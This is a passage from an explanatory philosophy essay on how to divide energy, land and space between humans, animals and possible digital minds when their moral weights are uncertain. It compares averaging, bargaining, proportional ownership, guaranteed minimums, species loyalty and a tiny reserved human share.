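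Brian Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He thinks we can solve it when only the facts are uncertain. Suppose we have decided to measure happiness by the firing of certain neurons, and we know that a human scores 1. Two elephants together might score 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. Their expected score is 1.25, so we should help the elephants rather than the human. The argument doesn't reverse, because the human's score is fixed.

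Tomasik thinks there is no such solution when the uncertainty is moral. Suppose two elephants matter half as much as a human on one moral theory and twice as much on another. If we set the human's value at 1 in both theories and average them, the elephants come out ahead, at 1.25. But we could multiply all the values in the first theory by 1,000 without changing anything it recommends, and then the human would come out ahead, at 500.5 to the elephants' 251. No fact determines which scale is right. So he warns against averaging a moral view on which a chicken counts two thirds as much as a human with one on which it counts a tenth as much.

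Some averages, such as the geometric mean, don't depend on which being we use as the standard. Multiplying 100 by a hundredth and taking the square root gives the digital mind a weight of 1. But with this method, any chance that a being counts for nothing, however small, reduces its weight to zero.

### Measuring everything against humans

Michael St. Jules argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that humans are the right standard for comparing moral weights. We know how bad pain is by feeling it, and learning more about the brain doesn't change how bad it is. If scientists found that people have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, a headache would matter as much as before. But we don't know how far other beings have experiences like ours, and St. Jules regards this mostly as a question of fact.

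He also points out that other standards can break down. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had considered one view on which helping a chicken is worth a hundredth as much as helping a human, and another on which it is worth nothing. If we used the value of helping a chicken as the standard, helping a human would be worth either 100 times as much or infinitely more, so even the slightest chance that chickens don't matter would decide the comparison in the human's favour.

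On St. Jules's approach, the digital mind in the example has an expected weight of 50. But if it has feelings, it could reason in the same way, measuring everything against its own experiences, and conclude that the human should get 980 units. A reader of the post on moral weights made this objection with an example in which a human and an alien have each lost a companion in space and can rescue only one companion. Each decides that the other's companion is more worth saving. St. Jules accepts that two impartial beings could disagree like this, because each knows only its own experiences and so has different evidence.

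Another reader imagined someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. She has no reason to favour humans or aliens, so she would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. Then she stubs her toe, measures other pains against that one, and pays two pennies to help the alien instead. She would do this however much the toe hurt, so she could have predicted that she would lose a penny overall. One reply is that no human starts without any experience of pain, though an AI might.

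A better reply is that the odds should depend on what she feels. If her toe hurts nearly as much as she had thought any pain could, she should think it less likely that the alien's pains are far worse. The same goes for us and the digital mind, so we can't assume that factors of 100 and 1/100 are equally likely. To work out better odds, we would have to know how bad we should have expected pain to be before we had felt any, and nobody has shown how to do that.

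Using humans as the standard is also less convincing for moral uncertainty. The post on moral weights suggests that two theories can share a scale if they value something for the same reasons. A unitarian and a believer in hierarchy might seem to value human pain for the same reasons, which would let us set the human's status at 1 on both views. If the mouse's status is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, it averages 0.55, and dividing resources in proportion to status gives the human about 65 per cent. But the believer in hierarchy could say that a mouse's pain has its ordinary value and that a human's higher status makes her pain ten times as important. The human's average status is then 5.5 times the mouse's, and she gets about 85 per cent. It is not obvious which description is right.

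St. Jules sees a similar difficulty within a single human life. We may not know whether an unpleasant feeling matters twice as much as a frustrated preference or half as much. On average, each then matters 1.25 times as much as the other. He would use each as the standard separately, then combine the results with a method that doesn't need a common scale.

### Delegates who bargain

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories like delegates to a parliament, with more influence for the theories we find more plausible. For example, suppose a trustee has 1,000 units of energy to divide between one human and one digital mind, and each unit would give either of them one unit of welfare. She is unsure which of two moral views is right. On the "digital-first" view, the digital mind's welfare counts 100 times as much as the human's. On the "human-first" view, it counts a hundredth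 as much. On both views she should maximise weighted welfare, so she should give all the energy to the digital mind if the first is right and all of it to the human if the second is.

If the delegates decided by majority vote, a view that the trustee thought 51 per cent likely would win everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have them bargain instead, using a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. We work out how much each delegate gains compared with what would happen if they failed to agree, raise each gain to the power of the trustee's credence in that view, and choose the division that makes the product largest. Let *x* be the digital mind's energy and *p* the trustee's credence in the digital-first view. If failing to agree leaves each delegate with the worst division by its own standards, the product is

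(99*x*)^*p* × (0.99(1,000 − *x*))^(1−*p*).

It is largest when *x* = 1,000*p*. With equal credences, each being gets 500 units, and with 10 per cent credence in the digital-first view, the digital mind gets 100. The numbers 99 and 0.99 don't affect the answer, so nobody has to find a common scale. The digital mind would get no more if its delegate said that it counted a million times as much as a human.

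The result depends heavily on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the human already has all the energy and would keep it without a deal, the human-first delegate has no reason to give any up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points and find no compelling reason to choose one. Some would again allow fanaticism. Suppose the trustee has 99 per cent credence in the human-first view. On that view, failing to agree is 100 times as bad as losing all the energy, while on the digital-first view it is no worse than losing the energy. The human-first delegate then has so much to lose from disagreement that the digital-first delegate gets all 1,000 units.

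Nash's solution also ranks giving each being 500 units equally with tossing a coin for the whole 1,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split resources would be equally happy with a coin toss. The answer can also change with how many decisions the trustee makes together. For example, she might also have farmland to divide, with the human-first delegate caring mostly about the land and the digital-first delegate mostly about the energy. She should halve both resources if she settles the two questions separately, but if she settles them together, both delegates do better when the human gets the land and the digital mind gets the energy.

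In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favored averaging the theories' values on a common scale over the bargaining approach. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

### Giving each view its own resources

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd proposes that each moral theory should own a share of our resources equal to our credence in it. Each theory has a delegate that can spend or trade this share. In the trustee's case, each delegate owns 500 units and gives them to its favourite recipient, so the division is the same as under Nash bargaining.

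The two approaches give different results when a theory is averse to risk. Suppose the human-first delegate values the human's energy by its square root, and each delegate ignores the other being. Nash bargaining then cuts the human's share from 500 units to about 333, because her delegate is more averse to the risk of getting nothing and so accepts less. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share, and his approach still gives her 500.

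Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a related theory and note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy already divides money between "worldviews" in roughly this way. They also show why delegates need to be able to make deals. Suppose water is about to flood two mineshafts, one holding 10 giraffes and the other 20 canaries. We are undecided between Singer's view, on which each life saved counts equally here, and Kagan's, on which a canary might count a quarter as much as a giraffe.

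| What we do | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Protect neither shaft, so that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks between the shafts, which kills them all | 0 | 0 |

Giving each view half the bricks would be the worst choice on both. A coin toss between protecting the giraffes and the canaries is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, so both delegates should agree to leave the shafts alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues give slightly lower values for this option but reach the same conclusion.

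When no deal is available and the resource cannot be divided, the delegates could draw lots, with chances equal to our credences. If we had 10 per cent credence in a theory that recommends pushing an innocent man in front of a runaway trolley, there could be a 10 per cent chance that we push him. One of the paper's authors finds such a lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they consider doing whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, but that lets the more probable view win outright.

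Under ownership, each view's share depends on the trustee's confidence in it, not on how many beings need help. This protects humans if the digital mind is copied, because a million copies would still have to share 500 units. That could be very unfair to the copies if they turned out to matter as much as we do.

The approach also depends on whether the trustee's uncertainty is moral or factual. Suppose she has 10 per cent credence in the digital-first view. If the views are rival moral theories, the digital mind gets 100 units. If they are estimates of how intensely the digital mind feels, she should average them instead. With the human's weight fixed at 1, the digital mind's expected weight is then about 10, and a proportional division gives it 909 units. St. Jules would mostly treat such questions as factual. But if there is no hidden fact about how a machine's states compare with ours,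 only a decision about how to classify them, the case for averaging is much weaker.

### A guaranteed minimum

The trustee could also give a minimum share to each being and divide the rest using her best estimate of their weights. The table compares this approach, with a minimum share of 200 units, to the others.

| Approach | Digital mind's energy, at 50% credence in the digital-first view | At 10% credence |
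|---|---|---|
| Expected weight, with the human as the standard | 980 | 909 |
| Expected weight, with the digital mind as the standard | 20 | 11 |
| Nash bargaining from the worst outcomes, or ownership by credence | 500 | 100 |
| 200 units each, and the rest by expected weight with the human as the standard | 788 | 745 |

Reserving a minimum of 200 units for the human works like insurance. If the digital-first view is true, the reserve gives up about a fifth of the good the energy could have done. If the human-first view is true, it secures about a fifth of that good even if the trustee gives everything else to the digital mind. She can see this without a common scale, but she still needs some way to divide the other 600 units.

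It is hard to decide who should get a minimum share. At two hundred units each, five recipients would use up all the energy. Tomasik considers a similar compromise about moral weight, in which each being gets a fixed weight for being an individual and a further weight that grows with the size of its brain. He compares this to the US Congress, where small states have as many senators as large ones but fewer representatives. He doubts that the compromise is right, because an insect and a bacterium would count almost equally if the fixed part were large. Giving a minimum share to every being that might matter has the same problem.

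One option is to guarantee less to each being but cover more beings. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, explains that the precautionary principle requires only protections that use fairly few resources for AI systems with a significant chance of sentience. This limits the waste if the systems feel nothing, but they could deserve far more if they do feel something. McClelland also doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of consciousness well enough to say which systems have a significant one.

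He suggests asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, a question researchers can make progress on even if consciousness remains a mystery. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so even without knowing whether sharks are conscious, we can be confident that they don't experience colour. Similarly, if an AI system has no states of the right kind, we can rule out pleasure and pain and leave it off the list. The test would leave out any artificial person that reasons and keeps promises but feels nothing, which is a mistake if such persons have moral standing.

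### Waiting

If the trustee could find out which view is true, she could give nearly all the energy to the right being. Splitting it evenly achieves only about half as much good on either view. Suppose waiting would waste a tenth of the energy, and she would split the rest evenly if she learned nothing. If *q* is the chance that she learns the answer, waiting achieves

0.9 × (*q* + (1 − *q*)/2)

of the possible good. This is more than a half as long as *q* is above about 11 per cent. So even a modest chance of learning can justify a delay, provided that nobody urgently needs the energy in the meantime.

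But the chance might be lower than that. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that we may never be able to remove our uncertainty, and McClelland expects little progress on why anything is conscious. With more research, we could still learn which systems have states that would be pleasant or painful if the systems were conscious. We are less likely to learn whether status comes in degrees, which philosophers could still be debating far into the future.

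We could also delay creating beings whose weight we don't know, which would prevent new claims from arising. Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on AI systems that might be conscious, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue against creating systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland objects that people disagree about which systems' consciousness is uncertain, since some are confident that today's language models feel nothing and others aren't. He thinks a version of the proposal that focuses on pleasant and unpleasant states is more promising.

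Waiting to divide resources makes most sense for distant stars, because nobody needs them yet and the first division might be permanent. Waiting would require an agreement that nobody settles them early. On Earth, waiting mostly favours humans, who already control the land and power stations, and a hen that lives for two years would die before it could benefit from a fair division that takes ten years to arrange.

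## What could reserve a share for humans?

Humans already control the land, the power stations and the computer chips. The simplest reason to let them keep these things is that they own them. On many moral theories, we have only limited duties to give our property away, and nobody may simply take it. A woman would then be allowed to keep heating her house with energy that could run a hundred digital minds.

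### What humans already own

This defence still holds if digital minds exist, because their existence doesn't cancel her right to the house. But it combines the claim that she owns the energy with the claim that giving it up would be too great a sacrifice. The second claim gets weaker as she gets richer, so it protects a comfortable life much better than it protects a vast estate. A duty that left her freezing might be too demanding, but it is hard to say that about a duty to give up her ten-thousandth star.

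A right to keep what one owns also protects only owners, so someone who owned nothing before advanced AI arrived would get no share from it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the wealth people have before advanced AI arrives turns into permanent property in space. In that scenario, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and there is a permanent underclass, though it is rich by 2026 standards.

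*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a case for letting digital minds hold property and make contracts, partly because they would then have less reason to use violence or deception to get what they want. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds keep multiplying until their pay only just covers their running costs, wages could fall too low for humans to live on. Humans who depended on wages could then lose out even if no one took their property.

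Animals own nothing, and farmed hens are property. If ownership were all that mattered, we could leave animals with no habitat, and a company that owned a conscious program could treat the program however it liked. Anyone who defends a human share by appealing to ownership must also say who can own things and what owners may not do to others.

### Loyalty to our own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans as such in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought humans matter more *to us*, but not from any cosmic point of view, since he thought there was none. His critics would rather favour beings that are rational or can suffer, but Williams replied that these features also matter because they matter to us.

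Bernard Williams imagined aliens who are wiser and better than us and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought we could resist them out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger one. Singer thinks we should instead side with the aliens if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Julian Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resisting, but Grau objects that this gives up on finding a moral justification.

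The aliens in this story already exist, so loyalty could still give us a reason to favour humans once digital minds exist. But digital minds would have the same reason to favour one another, and there might be far more of them. Moderate loyalty also adds little to a human's share when the digital mind is very efficient. In the first section's example, where returns diminish logarithmically, a utilitarian gives the human about 1 of the 1,000 units of energy. Giving her welfare ten times the weight would raise this to only about 10.

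States already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom mention this as a precedent, but note that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Williams thought that favouring humans differs from racism. Racists tend to offer reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. He also observed that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, and that animals never will. Digital minds might speak for themselves too, and they could reasonably ask for a better reason than that they are not human.

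It is also unclear who "us" includes. Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary, since we probably wouldn't be much bothered to learn that half of all people were made of silicon. Grau replies that we would still regard them as human, because our everyday idea of humanity doesn't depend on biology. If so, a digital copy of a human brain might also be one of us. Basing loyalty on shared social life would not reliably exclude digital minds either, because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, we may have closer ties to AI advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

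Williams didn't think loyalty to humans excuses cruelty to animals, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". Loyalty is more plausible as a reason to help our own first than as a reason to harm others or take what they need. But the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the question of which loyalties are acceptable, since people can be loyal to a race, a sex, a nation or a pet. Without an answer, the same defence could excuse a rich country that ignored a famine next door.

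### Bargaining from strength

Some contractarians derive our duties from the terms that self-interested parties would agree to. Humans could bargain for a large share now, because they own the chips and can refuse to build digital minds. Suppose humans could produce 10 units of wealth alone, digital minds could produce nothing without them, and together they could produce 1,000. If they split the gains from cooperation equally, humans get 505 units. Once digital minds can produce 980 units alone, cooperation adds only 10, and the same split gives humans 15.

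This defence therefore fails when humans need it most, unless an earlier agreement still binds the stronger side. Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to the view that might makes right, and that it offers no guidance to people who want to help the weak. Hens can't bargain, so the defence would excuse almost anything we do to them, and it would equally excuse powerful digital minds that treated us the same way.

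### Declining to create them

Digital minds can't make claims on us if nobody creates them. On the philosopher Jan Narveson's person-affecting view, morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. We would then have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist.

The view protects future humans less well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that creating digital minds would change which humans are born later, so those humans could not say they would otherwise have been better off. Some philosophers also hold that we must make sure the future contains more happiness than suffering, though we needn't fill it with happiness. If the future would otherwise contain a great deal of suffering, they might want us to create super-beneficiaries to offset it.

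Agar would also decline to create post-persons, who would have a higher moral status than ours. He assumes they would treat us exactly as morality requires, but thinks we could still suffer badly. Besides emergencies like the one at the nuclear plant, he describes "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We kill monkeys in medical experiments but wouldn't kill people, however useful the results would be.

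Whether post-persons could use us in this way depends on why persons are protected now. We would lose the protection when post-persons arrived if it exists because nobody has a higher status, but keep it if it exists because persons can reason about what to do. Agar prefers the first explanation because beings of each status we know of may be sacrificed to benefit those above them. But monkeys and carrots don't reason as persons do, so what we may do to them is no evidence against the second explanation.

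Agar's argument reserves no share for humans once post-persons exist. He says we could then complain only about the people who created them, not about the sacrifices that post-persons rightly imposed on us. The same would be true if he applied his argument to super-beneficiaries.

Douglas tests the argument by imagining a world with all of today's animals but no persons. A godlike observer could add persons, who would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it isn't at all clear that adding them would be wrong. Post-persons' lives might likewise be good enough to outweigh the harm to us.

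He also questions Agar's evidence that we would end up worse off, which is how animals have fared alongside humans. Humans often mistreat animals, but Agar's post-persons would never mistreat us. If morality requires us to compensate animals generously for the harm we do them, it might require post-persons to compensate us too. So someone who thinks we owe animals much more than they get has less reason to share Agar's fear.

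### When small benefits don't add up

Humans might also keep a share if other beings' gains can't always be added together. On a view called limited aggregation, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a life, but enough cases of permanent paralysis can. This would protect humans when each of the other beings would gain very little. For example, if a woman's energy supply could instead give each of a trillion digital minds a moment of slight pleasure, she could keep it even if their total pleasure would be greater than her loss.

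It would not protect her from a being like the one Lohmar imagines, whose welfare range is so great that even saving a human life is a tiny benefit by comparison. If tiny benefits never count against large ones, that being has absolute priority whenever its life is at stake, however many humans would die. Utilitarianism is better for humans here, because it would at least require saving them if there were enough of them.

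A defender could count every benefit above a certain size as relevant, and set the threshold so that saving a human is above it and saving a bee is below. Lohmar finds this "suspiciously convenient". Beings with a much greater welfare range would presumably set the threshold by what is large for them, and saving one of our lives would then fall below it.

Lohmar's own solution, which also counts benefits that are large for the recipient, makes human lives relevant again, but it does the same for bees' lives. He thinks it would be unfair never to help a species with a small welfare range, however much good we could do. He compares this with always saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare. By the same reasoning, humans would have to compete with many very simple digital minds, for which a little energy might mean the difference between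 life and death. A relevant claim can still be outweighed, so this solution doesn't guarantee humans any particular share.

### One part in ten thousand

A very small share might be enough for humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find it over 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

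If each side had an even chance of getting everything, both would do better to accept the compromise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that countries racing to build advanced AI should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The compromise also hedges against moral error, as bargaining among moral views does. A utilitarian should gamble instead only if she is more than 99.99 per cent sure that super-beneficiaries would win.

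Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain why humans would keep 90 per cent of the benefit. Presumably they assume that people benefit less and less from extra resources. The result then depends on how quickly that benefit falls and how much there is to divide.

Suppose human welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, and the total to be divided is *T* times what humans have today. The best humans could do is to get all of it. A share of 0.01 per cent would give them this fraction of the greatest possible improvement on today:

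log(*T*/10,000) / log *T* = 1 − 4/log₁₀ *T*.

The figures in the table are based on the generous assumption that humans today have all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and on the assumption that every star is as bright as the Sun.

| What there is to divide | Humans' 0.01%, compared with today | Fraction of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth | The same | 0% |
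| The Sun's whole output | 200,000 times as much | 57% |
| All 10²¹ stars that probes could reach | 2 × 10²⁶ times as much | 87% |

On this assumption, 90 per cent is slightly too high for the whole reachable universe and much too high for the solar system. If human welfare stops rising once people are very rich, humans might lose almost nothing from the compromise. If welfare rises with the square root of resources, a 0.01 per cent share gives humans only 1 per cent of the welfare they would get from having everything, however large the total. Mathers notes that Bostrom himself once suggested that future technology might offer humans new ways to live extremely well that require a lot of resources, which would make a small share less satisfactory.

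The compromise is much better suited to the stars than to today's economy. A share of 0.01 per cent of the world's electricity would give each person about 0.04 watts. For resources on Earth, humans would need a guaranteed amount, at least enough to live on, rather than a percentage.

If the total is large enough, a percentage reserved for humans has the advantage that it doesn't shrink when digital minds are copied. Hong's priority between groups has the same advantage. This matters because nobody knows how many digital minds there will be. Shiller thinks the expected number probably depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of certain kinds of minds.

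Shulman and Bostrom compare reserving resources for humans to supporting the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family, which most people think is acceptable. The rhino example is uncomfortable because if super-beneficiaries should set aside a little for humans, even though humans would use it inefficiently, then humans should presumably set aside at least as much for animals. Shulman and Bostrom also want a lasting settlement to protect animals, and they would accept some loss to humans to prevent the creation of minds with extremely bad lives.

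### Rules we would accept for ourselves

A reserve for humans might discriminate unfairly against digital minds. To check this, Shulman and Bostrom use two principles that Bostrom had proposed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to these principles, two minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of (*substrate non-discrimination*) or whether they were born or built (*ontogeny non-discrimination*).

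If engineers made a perfect digital copy of a woman's brain, with the same conscious experience, the copy would have the same moral status as she does. But the principles don't require us to treat very different minds alike. Some digital minds might differ more from one another than a human does from a cat, and treating them differently need not be unfair, though their differences could also give them stronger claims than ours.

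Excluding a perfect digital copy of a human from the human reserve merely because she runs on chips looks like discrimination by substrate. But if she and every copy she makes can claim from the reserve, a million copies could take as much as a million people would. The reserve therefore needs a limit on copying, even if digital minds unlike humans have no claim on it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest making parents pay in advance, which they think we might accept for humans who could reproduce as easily. They also suggest a quota of permits. To stop people winning elections by copying themselves, they suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share her vote with them. If she made 999 copies, she and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. Dividing her claim on the reserve in the same way would remove the incentive to make copies for profit, but it could leave the copies, who never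 chose this, with too little to live on.

Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* raises the same problem for a dividend paid from public natural resources. Unless the first headcount were instantaneous, people could have children or migrate to claim more. But counting only the people alive at one moment excludes everyone born later. Letting newcomers inherit part of their parents' share would solve this for both human children and digital copies.

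A rule that applies to everyone can still burden mainly one group. Here there is at least a good reason for the difference. The rule exists because digital minds can multiply within days and humans can't. There would be no such reason if human families could grow without limit at public expense while digital minds had to pay for every copy.

### Designing minds that agree

Humans might be unable to defend their reserve against minds that outnumber and outthink them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want it too. Many people would object if parents engineered their children's genes to make them respect their elders, though they accept teaching children that respect. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering children and designing digital minds. Parents can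 leave their children's genes alone, but programmers may have no choice but to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered ones, whereas a digital mind might accept the arrangement without inner conflict.

These differences may make it permissible to design such a mind, but its agreement can't make the division fair. Engineers could also design minds that would just as sincerely accept 0.01 per cent and leave the rest to humans. A better reason for accepting a small human reserve is that digital minds would lose very little by it.

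*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will face pressure to train AI systems to prefer servitude or to deny that they are sentient. It compares the possible outcome to factory-farmed chickens, which are bred to grow as fast as possible. The paper suggests requiring that sentient digital minds can express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave their circumstances. If minds with these abilities still supported reserving a share for humans, we would have better evidence that doing so did them no serious wrong.

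### Sharing out space

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends restricting claims on resources in space before anyone can make very large ones. Countries could ban such claims for a time or require approval from the United Nations. The restrictions might begin only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system would need broad international agreement. The paper says that the world isn't yet seriously considering how to divide other star systems even among people and countries, but that decisions about mining asteroids may soon set precedents.

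A share of space reserved for humans would also need protection. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Threats of punishment would therefore deter very little. The paper discusses a proposal from *AI 2040* that every probe sent to settle another star system should carry a superintelligent AI to stop the settlers from seizing others' resources.

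Such a guard could protect a small human reserve or a lasting share for digital minds. It could also protect the galaxies of a few people who happened to be rich when the division began, so countries would need to agree on the shares before launching the guard. If the guard were a digital mind, they would also have to decide what they owed it.
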